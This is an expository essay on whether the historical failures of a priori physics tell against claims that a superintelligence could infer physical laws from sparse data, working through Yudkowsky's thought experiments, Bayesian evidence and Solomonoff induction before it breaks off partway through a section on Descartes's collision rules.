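# Do the Failures of A Priori Physics Count Against Superintelligent Inference from Little Data?

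## Why are failed theories of physics brought into arguments about superintelligence?

A priori physics is the attempt to establish laws of nature mainly by reasoning from principles, with little use of observation. René Descartes built a physics of swirling matter this way in the seventeenth century. Arthur Eddington tried in the 1930s and 1940s to calculate the constants of nature from pure thought, and Albert Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. Physicists have since abandoned all three projects.

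Some writers on AI think that a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could work out a good deal of physics from sparse data. Sparse data means few observations, or many that mostly repeat the same information. Critics answer that brilliant people have already tried to work out physics with little help from observation, and that it went badly. Defenders reply that the thought experiments about AI assume a different kind of reasoning, in which the reasoner starts with a great many possible theories and uses the data to choose among them.

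Critics mostly make their argument in passing, in blog posts and comment threads, and seldom spell out its steps. The premises here are therefore a reconstruction. The argument from past failures runs roughly like this:

1. Descartes, Eddington, the later Einstein and others tried to reach laws of nature mainly by reasoning, and gave observation a minor role.
2. They were among the best reasoners of their time, and their theories failed.
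3. They failed because reasoning, however good, cannot do the work of observation.
4. A superintelligence that inferred physics from sparse data would have to let reasoning do the work of observation.
5. So the failures are evidence against a superintelligence inferring physics from sparse data.

The induction reply, in the same form:

1. A record of failure counts against a new reasoner only so far as the new reasoner works in the same way.
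2. The a priori physicists settled on principles and deduced a single theory from them.
3. The AI in the thought experiments considers many hypotheses, gives each a probability in advance, and shifts those probabilities with every observation.
4. That is a different way of working.
5. So the failures of a priori physics are little or no evidence about such an AI.

Even if every step of the reply holds, it only removes an objection and gives no positive reason to expect that the AI would succeed. Its historical account of how the old theorists worked could also turn out to be wrong.

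### Deduction, induction and evidence

Deduction draws out what the premises already contain. If every body near the ground falls with the same acceleration, and an apple is a body near the ground, then the apple falls with that acceleration. Nobody who accepts the premises can consistently reject the conclusion. But a valid deduction can still reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false.

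Induction means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. For example, a thousand apples have fallen, so the next one will fall too. The premise can be true and the conclusion false, since something may hold the next apple up. Abduction means proposing a new hypothesis that would explain the observations. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune. He also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist.

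Bayesian reasoning puts numbers on how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose a drawer holds 1,000 coins, of which 999 are fair and one has heads on both sides, and someone takes out a coin at random. The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before the data in question come in, and here the prior for the two-headed coin is one in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999. Now the coin lands heads. That result is certain with the two-headed coin and has a probability of one half with a fair one, so it is twice as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. This factor of two is the likelihood ratio, and a likelihood ratio of two to one is one bit of evidence. The rule for updating is short:

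posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Ten heads in a row provide ten bits of evidence that a coin always lands heads rather than being fair, a likelihood ratio of 1,024:1. This raises the odds from 1:999 to 1,024:999, slightly better than even. A single tail would rule out a coin that always lands heads.

Suppose the drawer held two double-headed coins, one from a mint in Paris and one from a mint in London. Both would land heads every time, so the likelihood ratio between the two origins is one, and a million flips of one of them would yield zero bits about which mint made it. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the available data fit more than one theory. Anyone who still prefers one of the theories has to rely on the prior.

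Abduction fits less neatly into this scheme. A human scientist considers a small set of possible theories and has to invent new ones. Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method that AI theorists often invoke, starts with every computable hypothesis, so it never needs to invent any. A real machine would be somewhere between the two.

### The story of the flickering stars

*That Alien Message* (2008), the thought experiment at the centre of the dispute, is a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by present standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, some of the stars change brightness one at a time, about one a second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. The light reaches Earth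 in step although the stars are scattered across the galaxy. If bright stands for one binary digit and dim for the other, somebody is sending a message at one bit a second.

The scientists find structure in the message long before they understand it. The first 32 bits and the next 32 differ in only seven places, so the message is highly redundant. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, it begins to repeat itself roughly, which suggests rows of 512 cells with 32 bits per cell. Everyone thinks of a picture in which each cell has four colour values. But neighbouring cells are more alike along rows than along columns, which should not happen in an ordinary picture on a symmetrical grid. The flickering stops after 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or around a month and a half.

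After years of work, scientists are left with two rival models. One describes the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other says the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change state by a fixed rule. As a check, teachers show gifted students only the first 32 of the 256 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. The students arrive at the same two models and find nothing better. Scientists also have complicated models that fit the entire grid closely, but nobody trusts them.

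The second grid comes ten years after the first. From its first 128 bits, the scientists can see that it fits small motions of objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next state of any leading automaton. The physicists turn to equations of motion. One group, which has deliberately looked at only the first 32 rows of the new grid, finds elegant equations that predict the remaining rows well, though the equations are too few to specify a whole universe. The third grid, another decade later, carries information about acceleration, which two snapshots could not show, and it forces a major revision of the favoured theory. The fourth grid adds little. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the theory predicts.

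The physicists' procedure is entirely inductive. They consider rival theories, test them on rows they have not seen, drop the automata when the second grid contradicts them, and revise the surviving theory to fit the third grid. Like any fiction, though, the story is weak evidence about the real world, because its author chose a universe with laws simple enough to find and a message that contained what the scientists needed.

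A commenter under the story in 2008 raised a subtler difficulty. Einstein's mind, the commenter wrote, grew up in a world of rich sensory experience, as did the minds of the fictional scientists, so they do not really start from the grid alone. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by arguing that minds that had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would still think of the possibility, because their mathematicians would have invented vector spaces and projections anyway. That is plausible, and it gives reasoning without data a real role in generating hypotheses. To that extent, the AI of the thought experiment resembles the a priori physicist.

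### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky notes that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein used it in general relativity, his theory of gravity. In a passage that readers have argued about ever since, Yudkowsky then writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by "the third frame of a falling apple". Newtonian mechanics might still seem more probable to the machine, he allows, but general relativity would be "under direct consideration". The machine "might guess it from the first frame" if it also saw how a bent blade of grass holds itself up. The third frame matters because one frame gives a position, two give a speed, and three are the fewest that can show a change of speed.

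Three claims about a machine and general relativity are easily confused. The machine might think of the theory, meaning that it counts the theory as a live possibility. It might judge the theory the most probable of the possibilities it is considering. Or it might know the theory well enough to use it, for example to predict an effect that nobody has filmed or to design a device that depends on it. A machine that gave Newtonian mechanics a probability of 90 per cent and general relativity 0.1 per cent would have done only the first. Yudkowsky asserts that the machine would think of general relativity. He allows that it might rank Newtonian mechanics higher, and he does not discuss use in the passage.

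Many readers have taken him to mean more. titotal (2023), a computational physicist who writes under that name, tried to refute the passage in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* On titotal's reading, the machine would rank Newtonian gravity near the top after three frames of the apple, and one frame of the apple with one of the grass would give general relativity a "decently high likelihood". titotal acknowledges a weaker reading, in which the machine merely invents the equations while playing with mathematics, but rejects it because a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equation without deducing anything. titotal cares whether the frames supply knowledge that the machine could use. Most of the critique concerns physics, for instance that the pull between two apples is far too weak for any webcam to record.

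titotal misquotes the key phrase as "under active consideration", which hardly changes the sense. The monkey is a better point. A theory buried in an endless list with a negligible probability is not under consideration in any useful meaning of the words, so Yudkowsky must mean that the machine would give general relativity enough probability to be worth keeping track of. He does not say how much that is. His wording still falls well short of "decently high", and it is a long way from deduction.

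The story's plot also supports the narrower reading. After millennia of frames, the humans still do not fully know the physics of the other universe. They learn it only after they have talked the aliens into giving them Internet access, read some of the aliens' physics papers, and spent about a century on the alien counterpart of predicting how proteins fold. Since the humans stand for the AI and the aliens for us, the AI in this parable gains usable physics by reading the results of other people's experiments, not from the grids alone.

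### The limit that Yudkowsky grants

Critics sometimes write as if believers in powerful inference thought that intelligence could do without data. In the same story Yudkowsky says outright that a theoretical limit exists. Each additional bit, he writes, "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half" of the remaining probability. The arithmetic is simple when every hypothesis makes a definite prediction. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict a bright star next and the rest predict a dim one. A bright star eliminates the share 1 − *p*, a dim star eliminates the share *p*, and the expected loss is therefore

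*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than one half and reaches it only when *p* is one half. A surprising bit can remove far more. If *p* is 0.9, a dim star wipes out nine tenths of the probability, but the reasoner expects that to happen only one time in ten.

Yudkowsky grants two further limits. A redundant message cannot convey more than its compressed version does, and a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation across the worlds that the reasoner thinks probable. He complains that people hear the word "limit" and imagine one close to human performance. Inefficient reasoners need more observations. A reasoner who halves the field with each observation goes from a billion hypotheses to one in about 30 steps, whereas one who eliminates only a quarter each time needs about 72. Yudkowsky compares the fictional scientists with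 Solomonoff induction and finds that they fall far short of it. Yet he would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a Bayesian superintelligence will never come close to using its sensory data efficiently.

Three months before the story, he had made the point about observation more bluntly in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008), writing "To form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it". His argument comes from physics. As a closed system evolves, the volume of its possible states, counting the positions and momenta of all its particles, stays the same. A device can therefore squeeze one part of the system into fewer states only by spreading another part over more. Maxwell's demon is a tiny imaginary agent that sorts the fast molecules in a gas from the slow ones and so extracts useful work from lukewarm matter. To do this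 it needs accurate beliefs about the molecules, and those beliefs are a physical correlation between its memory and the gas. If it could get this correlation without interacting with the gas, it could turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes. This is physically impossible, so no clever argument can give someone true knowledge of something they have never observed in any way.

Readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, know the same idea through the image that nobody can draw a map of a city with the blinds closed. When one reader asked where the image came from, in *Which is the article that describes drawing the map of the city?*, others answered that it is a small part of several posts.

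Yudkowsky makes one exception, for logical truths, which he sets aside as a complication he had not yet worked out. The exception is important for physics because a mathematician behind closed blinds can prove theorems about curved spaces, as Riemann did, but cannot find out whether the space outside is curved. Yudkowsky and the critics of a priori physics agree on this principle, but they differ over how much a strong reasoner could learn from a small amount of observation.

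### Who compares AI arguments with failed physics?

The clearest early example is *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), a post by Mark Friedenbach, who ran a LessWrong reading group on Yudkowsky's essays until he gave it up that year. He objected that the essays on quantum physics and AI offer "definitive conclusions drawn from thought experiments only". He argued that thought experiments can help people notice their confusion and suggest real experiments, but that they are not evidence and should not raise the probability of a hypothesis. He cited Einstein, whose thought experiments made special relativity persuasive, but said the theory was right only because observation bore it out.

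In the discussion below the post, he made the comparison with failed physics himself. He wrote that updating on a convincing thought experiment is the kind of thinking that led the ancients to conclude that rest is the natural state of things, because everything on Earth eventually stops, and that the planets must belong to a separate realm, because they keep moving. The ancients' theory did go wrong, but it is an odd example for his purpose because they had plenty of observations. All their earthly observations came from a world full of friction, and a theory with friction and inertia would have fitted the same facts. Their error came at least as much from their data and the hypotheses they failed to consider as from any reliance on thought experiments.

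In the same thread, a commenter who reported having training in physics said that Einstein had been lucky early and that physicists tell his later career as "a cautionary tale". The commenter also claimed, wrongly, that Einstein made no significant contribution after 1916. His work on the statistics of quantum gases dates from the 1920s, and his best-known paper on quantum entanglement from 1935. Another participant had heard a version of the tale in which Einstein's methods were sound but he aimed too high. A third doubted that luck could explain even his first success, because the chance of picking a correct theory of physics at random is so small.

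In one exchange in the thread, a commenter put that doubt into numbers. Suppose someone begins with odds of 9,999,999 to 1 against a theory, comes to think it worth testing at 99 to 1 against, and after the test holds it at 99 to 1 in favour. The commenter estimated about 20 bits of evidence for the step before the test and 10 for the test itself. The correct figures are nearer 17 and 13, but more than half of the evidence still went into choosing which theory to test. If Einstein did something like this, that evidence came either from earlier observations or from his sense of what a good theory looks like, and the dispute about AI depends on how much each can supply.

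Others in the discussion objected to how AI itself was being imagined. One wrote that people worried about AI seem to imagine a near-optimal Bayesian reasoner with an extremely strong prior, able to model the world accurately from a handful of observations and almost no experiments. This objection is more precise than the comparison with Descartes, because the commenter identified the prior as the place where a priori judgement would enter a Bayesian machine.

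A related but more recent comparison is with perpetual motion. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, wondered whether the billions now going into superintelligence are the modern equivalent of arguing for a car that needs no fuel. He takes inspiration from Maxwell's demon and looks for a counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics that would rule out the more extravagant claims about superintelligence. Yudkowsky had already used both the law and the demon in 2008 to explain why a mind needs evidence, so the law alone does not show which of them is right.

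Some people defend reasoning from little data without relying on induction. In a comment thread at Understanding AI, a newsletter where readers were still quoting the apple passage, one commenter argues that Newtonian gravity is inherently strange because it has to act instantaneously at any distance, and that the case against instant action came mostly from thought experiments about inertia. This is a defense of a priori physics, so the induction reply does not protect it from the objection that such physics has often failed.

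### Why did the old theories fail?

The third premise of the argument from past failures is that these theories failed because reasoning cannot replace observation. The failures could have other explanations, each with a different consequence for AI.

The theorists may have failed through bad method, by trusting false principles, ignoring rival theories or explaining away results that did not fit. A machine that weighs many hypotheses against the data would not have to repeat those mistakes. Or they may have had too little computation. Perhaps the right theory was within reach of their evidence, but they could not search through enough alternatives or work out the consequences of the ones they had. A superintelligence would have a large but limited advantage there. The remaining possibility is underdetermination, meaning that the data of the time fitted several theories and only new observations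 could have told them apart. In that case the induction reply would be true but would not help, because a perfect Bayesian with the same data would have been left with the same theories and only its prior to choose between them.

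## How does Solomonoff induction get from data to laws, and what does it guarantee?

Defenders of the induction reply usually have in mind an ideal reasoner that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, described in 1964. Solomonoff wanted a general way to predict how a string of binary digits will continue. The task is broad because a film, a star catalogue or a table of planetary positions can be written as a string of digits, and a law of nature that predicts later observations will also predict later digits.

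### The method, step by step

The method needs a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. It then goes like this:

1. Write everything observed so far as a string of bits, *x*.
2. List every possible program for the machine. A program is itself a string of bits, so the list is endless but orderly.
3. Give each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program weighs half as much.
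4. Run the programs and discard every one whose output contradicts *x*.
5. Add up the weights of the surviving programs that print a 1 next, do the same for those that print a 0, and predict in proportion.

Each program is a hypothesis about how the world produces the observations. Step 4 is the simplest form of Bayesian updating, because the observations have probability one under a program that prints *x* and zero under a program that prints something else.

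*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) uses the example of a string of ten zeros. One short program prints zeros forever, and a longer one prints ten zeros and then only ones. Suppose the programs are 100 and 150 bits long. Both fit the data, but the all-zeros program gets 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as much weight. If these were the only programs that fit the data, the method would put the chance that the next digit is a one at about one in a quadrillion. If a one came up anyway, it would rule out the all-zeros program, and the longer program would get all the weight.

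The total weight of the programs that agree with *x* is the universal prior probability of *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of another program. *M*(*x*) is also the probability that the machine will print something beginning with *x* if someone feeds it coin flips instead of a program. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is *M*(*x*1) / (*M*(*x*0) + *M*(*x*1)), where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1.

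The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list of results itself. The shortest program usually contributes most of the sum, so *M*(*x*) is roughly 2^(−*K*(*x*)).

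Real measurements contain noise, so a program that prints them exactly must contain both a law and the corrections to its predictions. A law that fits better needs fewer corrections, so the method trades simplicity against fit by comparing the total length of law and corrections. A program that simply stores the data fits perfectly, but it is about as long as the data and therefore has very little weight. The physicists in Yudkowsky's story, who distrusted complicated models that fitted the whole grid, were applying the same rule by instinct.

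Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) doesn't simply assume that simple theories deserve more weight, but derives this by treating all programs of equal length as equally probable. Among all programs of exactly 100 bits, a program that needs only 90 bits appears 1,024 times, once for each possible setting of the 10 unused bits, while a program that needs all 100 appears once. The shorter program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter take this as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler theories.

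### What the convergence theorem bounds

Solomonoff proved the main guarantee in 1978. Suppose that some computable process, which may involve chance, generates the digits. Write *K* for the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, the error is the gap between the probability that the method gives to a 1 and the true probability. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result compactly:

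total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*

The bound applies to the total expected squared prediction error over the entire sequence, however long, up to a constant that depends on the machine. For a process whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 347.

The proof starts from the weight the method gives the true process, which is about 2^(−*K*). The probability the method gives to any string is therefore at least 2^(−*K*) times the true probability. This means the likelihood ratio between the true process and the method's forecasts can never exceed 2^*K*, or *K* bits of evidence for the true process. Whenever the method's probability is off by an amount *a*, the next digit adds on average at least 2*a*² / ln 2 bits to that evidence. Since the total is at most *K* bits, the squared errors add up to at most *K* ln 2 / 2 on average.

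The number of errors that a limit of 347 allows depends on their size, because the limit applies to the sum of the squared errors. The method could be certain of the wrong digit 347 times, give even odds 1,386 times on a digit that the true process had fixed completely, or be off by one percentage point about three and a half million times.

This proof depends less on the simplicity weighting than one might expect. In the more general version in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, *K* ln 2 becomes ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the reasoner's prior for the true process. A physicist with an ordinary list of theories who gives the true one a prior of one in a million has a bound of about 7. In the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher of science Sterkenburg concludes that the method is reliable because it gives some weight to every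 computable process, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He also notes that one can define the same family of predictors without referring to short programs.

The theorem also assumes that nature is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". This is a smaller worry than it seems, because on any sequence, computable or not, the method's total loss in bits exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of that predictor's program.

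A more serious limitation for claims about physics is that the theorem bounds only prediction errors, and a reasoner can predict well without having found the law. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence made of one complicated image, about a million bits long, repeated forever. Before the sequence begins, the bound on the errors is on the order of a million. After one copy it is tiny, because a very short program can repeat the image. A webcam pointed at a still room would produce a similar sequence, and Solomonoff induction would soon predict its frames almost perfectly without learning any physics.

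The bound also doesn't fix when the errors occur. Suppose that a false law is 200 bits shorter than the true one, and that the two agree about the first million observations. The method will rely mainly on the false law for all of those observations and make almost no errors. When the laws begin to disagree, it will err for a while and then switch. Its total errors stay within the bound, even though it was confidently wrong about the law for a long time. If the observations never separate the two laws, it will prefer the false one forever. Newtonian mechanics was also a false law that made nearly errorless predictions for a long time.

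Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on future errors that depends on how complex the true process is, given the data so far. The bound is small if the future resembles the past. If the process is about to do something new, the past data help little, and the reasoner cannot know in advance which case it is in.

### How much evidence does a longer theory need?

The weights lead to a simple rule for two rival theories. Suppose that theory B is 200 bits longer than theory A. Its prior odds against A are 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10⁶¹. Taking logarithms to base two of the updating rule gives

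log₂(odds of B against A) = bits of evidence for B − extra length of B.

The odds are even after 200 bits of evidence and about a thousand to one in favour of B after 210. Observations on which the theories agree add no evidence, however many there are.

A law's length includes its constants. A constant given to ten decimal digits takes about 33 bits, so three such constants add about 100 bits to a theory. A formula that yielded one of these constants would shorten the theory if the formula took fewer than 33 bits to write. Eddington's aim can be described as finding such formulas.

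The number of measurements it takes to collect 200 bits depends on their precision. Suppose that theory B is true and predicts a value *m*, while A predicts *m* + *d*. A measurement comes out at *m* + *e*, where *e* is a random error that follows a Gaussian bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of B is

[(*e* − *d*)² − *e*²] / (2*s*²) = (*d*² − 2*de*) / (2*s*²).

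The errors average out to zero, so the term with *e* disappears from the average. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits:

average evidence per independent measurement = *d*² / (2*s*² ln 2) bits.

Information theorists call this kind of average a relative entropy, and the proof of the convergence theorem adds up the same quantity. Because of the square, the evidence falls quickly as the difference between the theories shrinks.

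| Difference between predictions | Average bits per measurement | Measurements for 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the error | 72 | 3 |
| equal to the error | 0.72 | 278 |
| one tenth of the error | 0.0072 | about 28,000 |
| one hundredth of the error | 0.000072 | about 2.8 million |

These are averages. When the difference equals the error, nearly a third of single measurements favour the wrong theory. The formula also requires independent errors. If a scale reads a gram too heavy, every weighing has the same error, and the evidence stops growing long before the formula implies. A very large data set can therefore contain little evidence. A powerful reasoner could need far less data if it can raise *d* by choosing cleverly what to measure, or lower *s* by using a better instrument. Three good measurements may then provide as much evidence as millions of poor ones. A machine that only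 receives frames from a webcam can't choose what to measure or improve its instrument.

### Who chooses the machine?

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which depends on the programming language. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translator, so a string's complexity on one machine exceeds its complexity on another by at most the length of the translator. This is the invariance theorem. The bound is the same for all strings, so it hardly matters for a sequence of a billion bits. But if the translator takes 1,000 bits and the data amount to 500, the choice of language can outweigh the data.

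Neth illustrates the problem with a "gruesome" machine. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes things that are green if already observed and blue if not. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one. On an ordinary machine, an endless string of zeros is simpler than a string that changes to ones. A gruesome machine has the change built in as a basic command, so the string that changes is simpler on that machine. Neth sees nothing in Solomonoff's theory that makes the ordinary machine the right one.

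Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short string and any continuation, somebody can choose a machine that predicts that continuation. They reply that the choice matters only for short sequences, because predictions on different machines converge as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and Neth accept this convergence, though they note that it can fail on exceptional sequences. But it concerns the long run. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, the difference between the complexities on two machines "can be literally anything".

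Rathmanner and Hutter also reply that background knowledge can be put in front of the data. If the string begins with everything science has already found out, it is long from the start, and the choice of universal machine hardly matters. This is a good reply for working scientists and for an AI that has read their papers, but it is not available to an AI that has seen only three frames of video, the case the apple passage describes.

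How much this matters in practice is hard to judge. Gruesome machines are contrived, and a defender can reasonably restrict the choice to languages a programmer might actually use. Two such languages will often rank theories the same way, because even a long translator between them may change the lengths of competing theories by the same amount. But the choice of language is harder to dismiss in physics than in the emerald example. General relativity is short in a language with the geometry of curved spaces built in, and much longer in one that has only numbers and straight lines. Whoever picks the language therefore decides in advance what sort of law counts as simple. Descartes and Einstein made similar decisions, though they did not express them as a choice of machine.

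### Bridge rules

The laws of physics alone do not predict what a camera will record. A hypothesis that accounts for a video must also include bridge rules, which describe how the laws produce those particular pixels. For the falling apple, these rules cover the camera, the lens, the light, the size of the planet and the presence of apples.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of everything is complete only when it includes a description of the observer. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states his principle as minimising the sum of two lengths, that of the theory and that of the description that locates the observer in it. The second length is needed because, in an extreme case, a program of a few lines can print every finite string of bits, one after another, and its output will include an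 exact record of every experiment ever done. But specifying where that record begins takes about as many bits as the record itself contains, so the program explains nothing.

Bridge rules weaken a popular calculation used to argue that a short video would be enough for an ideal reasoner. The calculation puts general relativity at a few thousand bits of code at most, ignoring running time, and a handful of frames at megabytes, so the data would be a thousand times larger than the law. But the code has to print the frames, and the laws may be a small fraction of what it needs for that. The megabytes also consist largely of leaves, shadows and sensor noise, which have little bearing on gravity.

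Solomonoff induction favors short programs, which is not quite the same as favoring simple laws of nature, because a bit of law and a bit of bridge rule count equally toward a program's length. Suppose the true laws take 2,000 bits and their bridge rules 50,000, while a set of false laws takes 5,000 bits and its bridge rules 46,000. The false laws are more than twice as long, but the false package is 1,000 bits shorter in total, so it gets more weight until the evidence against it reaches 1,000 bits.

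Defenders have a strong answer when the comparison is between two physical theories that share their bridge rules. Newtonian gravity and general relativity both need a camera, a planet and an apple, and the length of any shared rules cancels in the odds between the theories. It doesn't cancel when the rival is not a physical theory. A program might describe the video as a red patch that moves down the picture by a growing number of pixels. That program needs no planet or lens, and for three frames it would probably be shorter than any program that contains a law of gravity.

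The advantage shifts to physics as the observations become more varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physical theory and its bridge rules take 100,000 bits plus 1,000 for each kind of phenomenon, while a catalogue of surface patterns takes 3,000 bits for each kind. The two are equally long at 50 kinds of phenomenon, and beyond that the physical theory is shorter. The trade-off is general. Deep laws make up for their length by covering many different things, so a reasoner with little variety in its data has less reason to adopt them, however intelligent it is.

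### No computer can run the method

To find the shortest program that prints a string, one would have to know which of the shorter programs will eventually print it. Some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify those that do. *K* and *M* are therefore uncomputable, however much computing time is available. A computer can approach *M* from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never establish how close it has come. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of such quantities, and more computing can make the estimate worse before it gets better.

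The problem isn't specific to Solomonoff's definition. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by writing down, at each step, the digit the predictor rates less probable. The predictor never does better than chance on this sequence, however long the sequence gets. Yet the sequence is computable, because we can generate it by running the predictor and choosing the other digit each time. So every computable predictor fails to learn at least one computable pattern, and no real machine can have the full guarantee of the theorem.

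The usual answer comes from Solomonoff, who in 1997 called his method a "gold standard" for systems that do induction. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which nobody can compute but strong programs approach. They cite practical descendants, including file compressors and context tree weighting, an algorithm that efficiently averages over a very large family of simple predictors. Sterkenburg objects that the comparison gives no guidance, because for any computable predictor, somebody can define a universal machine on which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to advice to consider many hypotheses. He thinks it is more useful to ask what bias a learning method has and where that bias is appropriate.

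Neth adds that the standard replies cannot be combined. Convergence is supposed to answer worries about the choice of machine, and approximation is supposed to answer worries about uncomputability. But convergence depends on every predictor giving some weight to every computable sequence, and by Putnam's argument no computable predictor does. Two computable approximations can rule out different sequences, and then more data need not bring them together. Each may even have to allow some chance that shared evidence will drive them towards complete disagreement. One could answer that the approximations are only aids to calculation and the reasoner's real probabilities are the ideal ones, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have probabilities that no physical process could compute.

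This is a sound argument against calling Solomonoff induction a universal and objective starting point, but a weaker argument that machines will be bad at physics. Putnam's sequence is constructed to defeat one particular predictor, and nobody has found nature to behave like that. A machine could fail on such sequences and still find every law that physicists care about. For sparse data, Legg (2006) makes a more damaging point in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, noting that practical methods in this family have "significantly reduced data efficiency" compared with the ideal. The thought experiments depend on data efficiency, and practical methods do not automatically match the ideal's.

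### What follows when data are few

Solomonoff induction does support one of the defenders' main claims. The evidence that a theory needs grows with its length, and the mathematics doesn't tie it to the amount that human scientists used. A law with a 1,000-bit program starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and 1,000 well-chosen bits (125 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text) would bring it level with everything else on the list. Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't support the argument that a better reasoner would need centuries of observation because physics did.

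The guarantee, however, is weak at the beginning of a sequence. For a 1,000-bit process, the bound allows pure guessing on the first 1,386 digits, so it places no useful limit on the errors in any shorter record. If the bridge rules and the details of the scene bring the process to a million bits, the bound allows pure guessing on about the first 1.4 million digits. The method may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

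An ideal reasoner would consider general relativity before seeing any frames of the apple, because it gives every computable theory some prior weight. The important question is how large that weight is. In the earlier example, the machine gives Newtonian mechanics 90 per cent and general relativity 0.1 per cent, which is odds of 900 to 1, or just under ten bits. If the frames do not separate the two theories, general relativity must be at most ten bits longer than Newtonian mechanics, bridge rules included, to get those odds. If it were 200 bits longer, the odds against it would be about 10⁶⁰ to 1, and countless theories that nobody will ever write down would have similar weight.

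The gap could be ten bits or several hundred, depending on the language used to write the two theories. With so few data, the ranking comes almost entirely from the prior, and so from the reasoner's judgement about which laws are simple, made before it observed any falling object.

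## How did the theorists who failed actually reason?

Critics blame the a priori physicists for making the same kind of judgement, deciding what nature's laws must look like before the evidence was in. According to the induction reply, these theorists settled on principles and deduced a single theory from them, which a Bayesian would not do. This historical claim holds up less well than either side tends to assume. Descartes, the Victorian physicists who thought atoms were vortices, Eddington and the later Einstein are enough to test it, though Immanuel Kant, G. W. F. Hegel and the cosmologist E. A. Milne would be further cases.

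### Descartes's immovable ball

Descartes thought that matter fills all of space and that everything in nature happens because pieces of matter push one another, so his physics needed rules for collisions. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he derived them from theology. He argued that God never changes and therefore keeps the quantity of motion in the world exactly as it was at the beginning. Descartes measured that quantity by multiplying each body's size by its speed and adding up the results. He ignored direction, so a ball that bounced straight back at the same speed had the same quantity of motion as before.

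Descartes also reasoned from God's unchanging nature that a body left alone stays as it is and that a moving body tends to go on in a straight line. Newton later built both ideas into his first law of motion. A few pages later, the same method led Descartes to a badly mistaken idea about physics.

The bad idea is his fourth collision rule. A ball B, moving at speed *v*, hits a slightly larger ball C that is at rest. The reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Physics* reconstructs it from the book and a letter of 1645, goes roughly like this:

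1. If B pushes C along, the two must move off together at some common speed *u*. The quantity of motion stays the same, so (B + C) × *u* = B × *v*.
2. C is larger than B, so *u* is less than half of *v*. B would have to give C more than half of its motion.
3. A body at rest resists being moved, and it resists a fast body more than a slow one, in proportion to the speed. B therefore gains no advantage by arriving faster.
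4. In any contest of forces the stronger wins, and here C is stronger. B bounces back at its full speed, and C does not move.

In the letter, he added that nature makes the smallest change that will resolve a conflict. If B bounces back, only its direction changes. If it pushed C, it would lose both speed and some of what he called its determination, roughly its tendency to move in a given direction. It follows that a 99-gram ball could never move a stationary 100-gram ball, however fast it was going.

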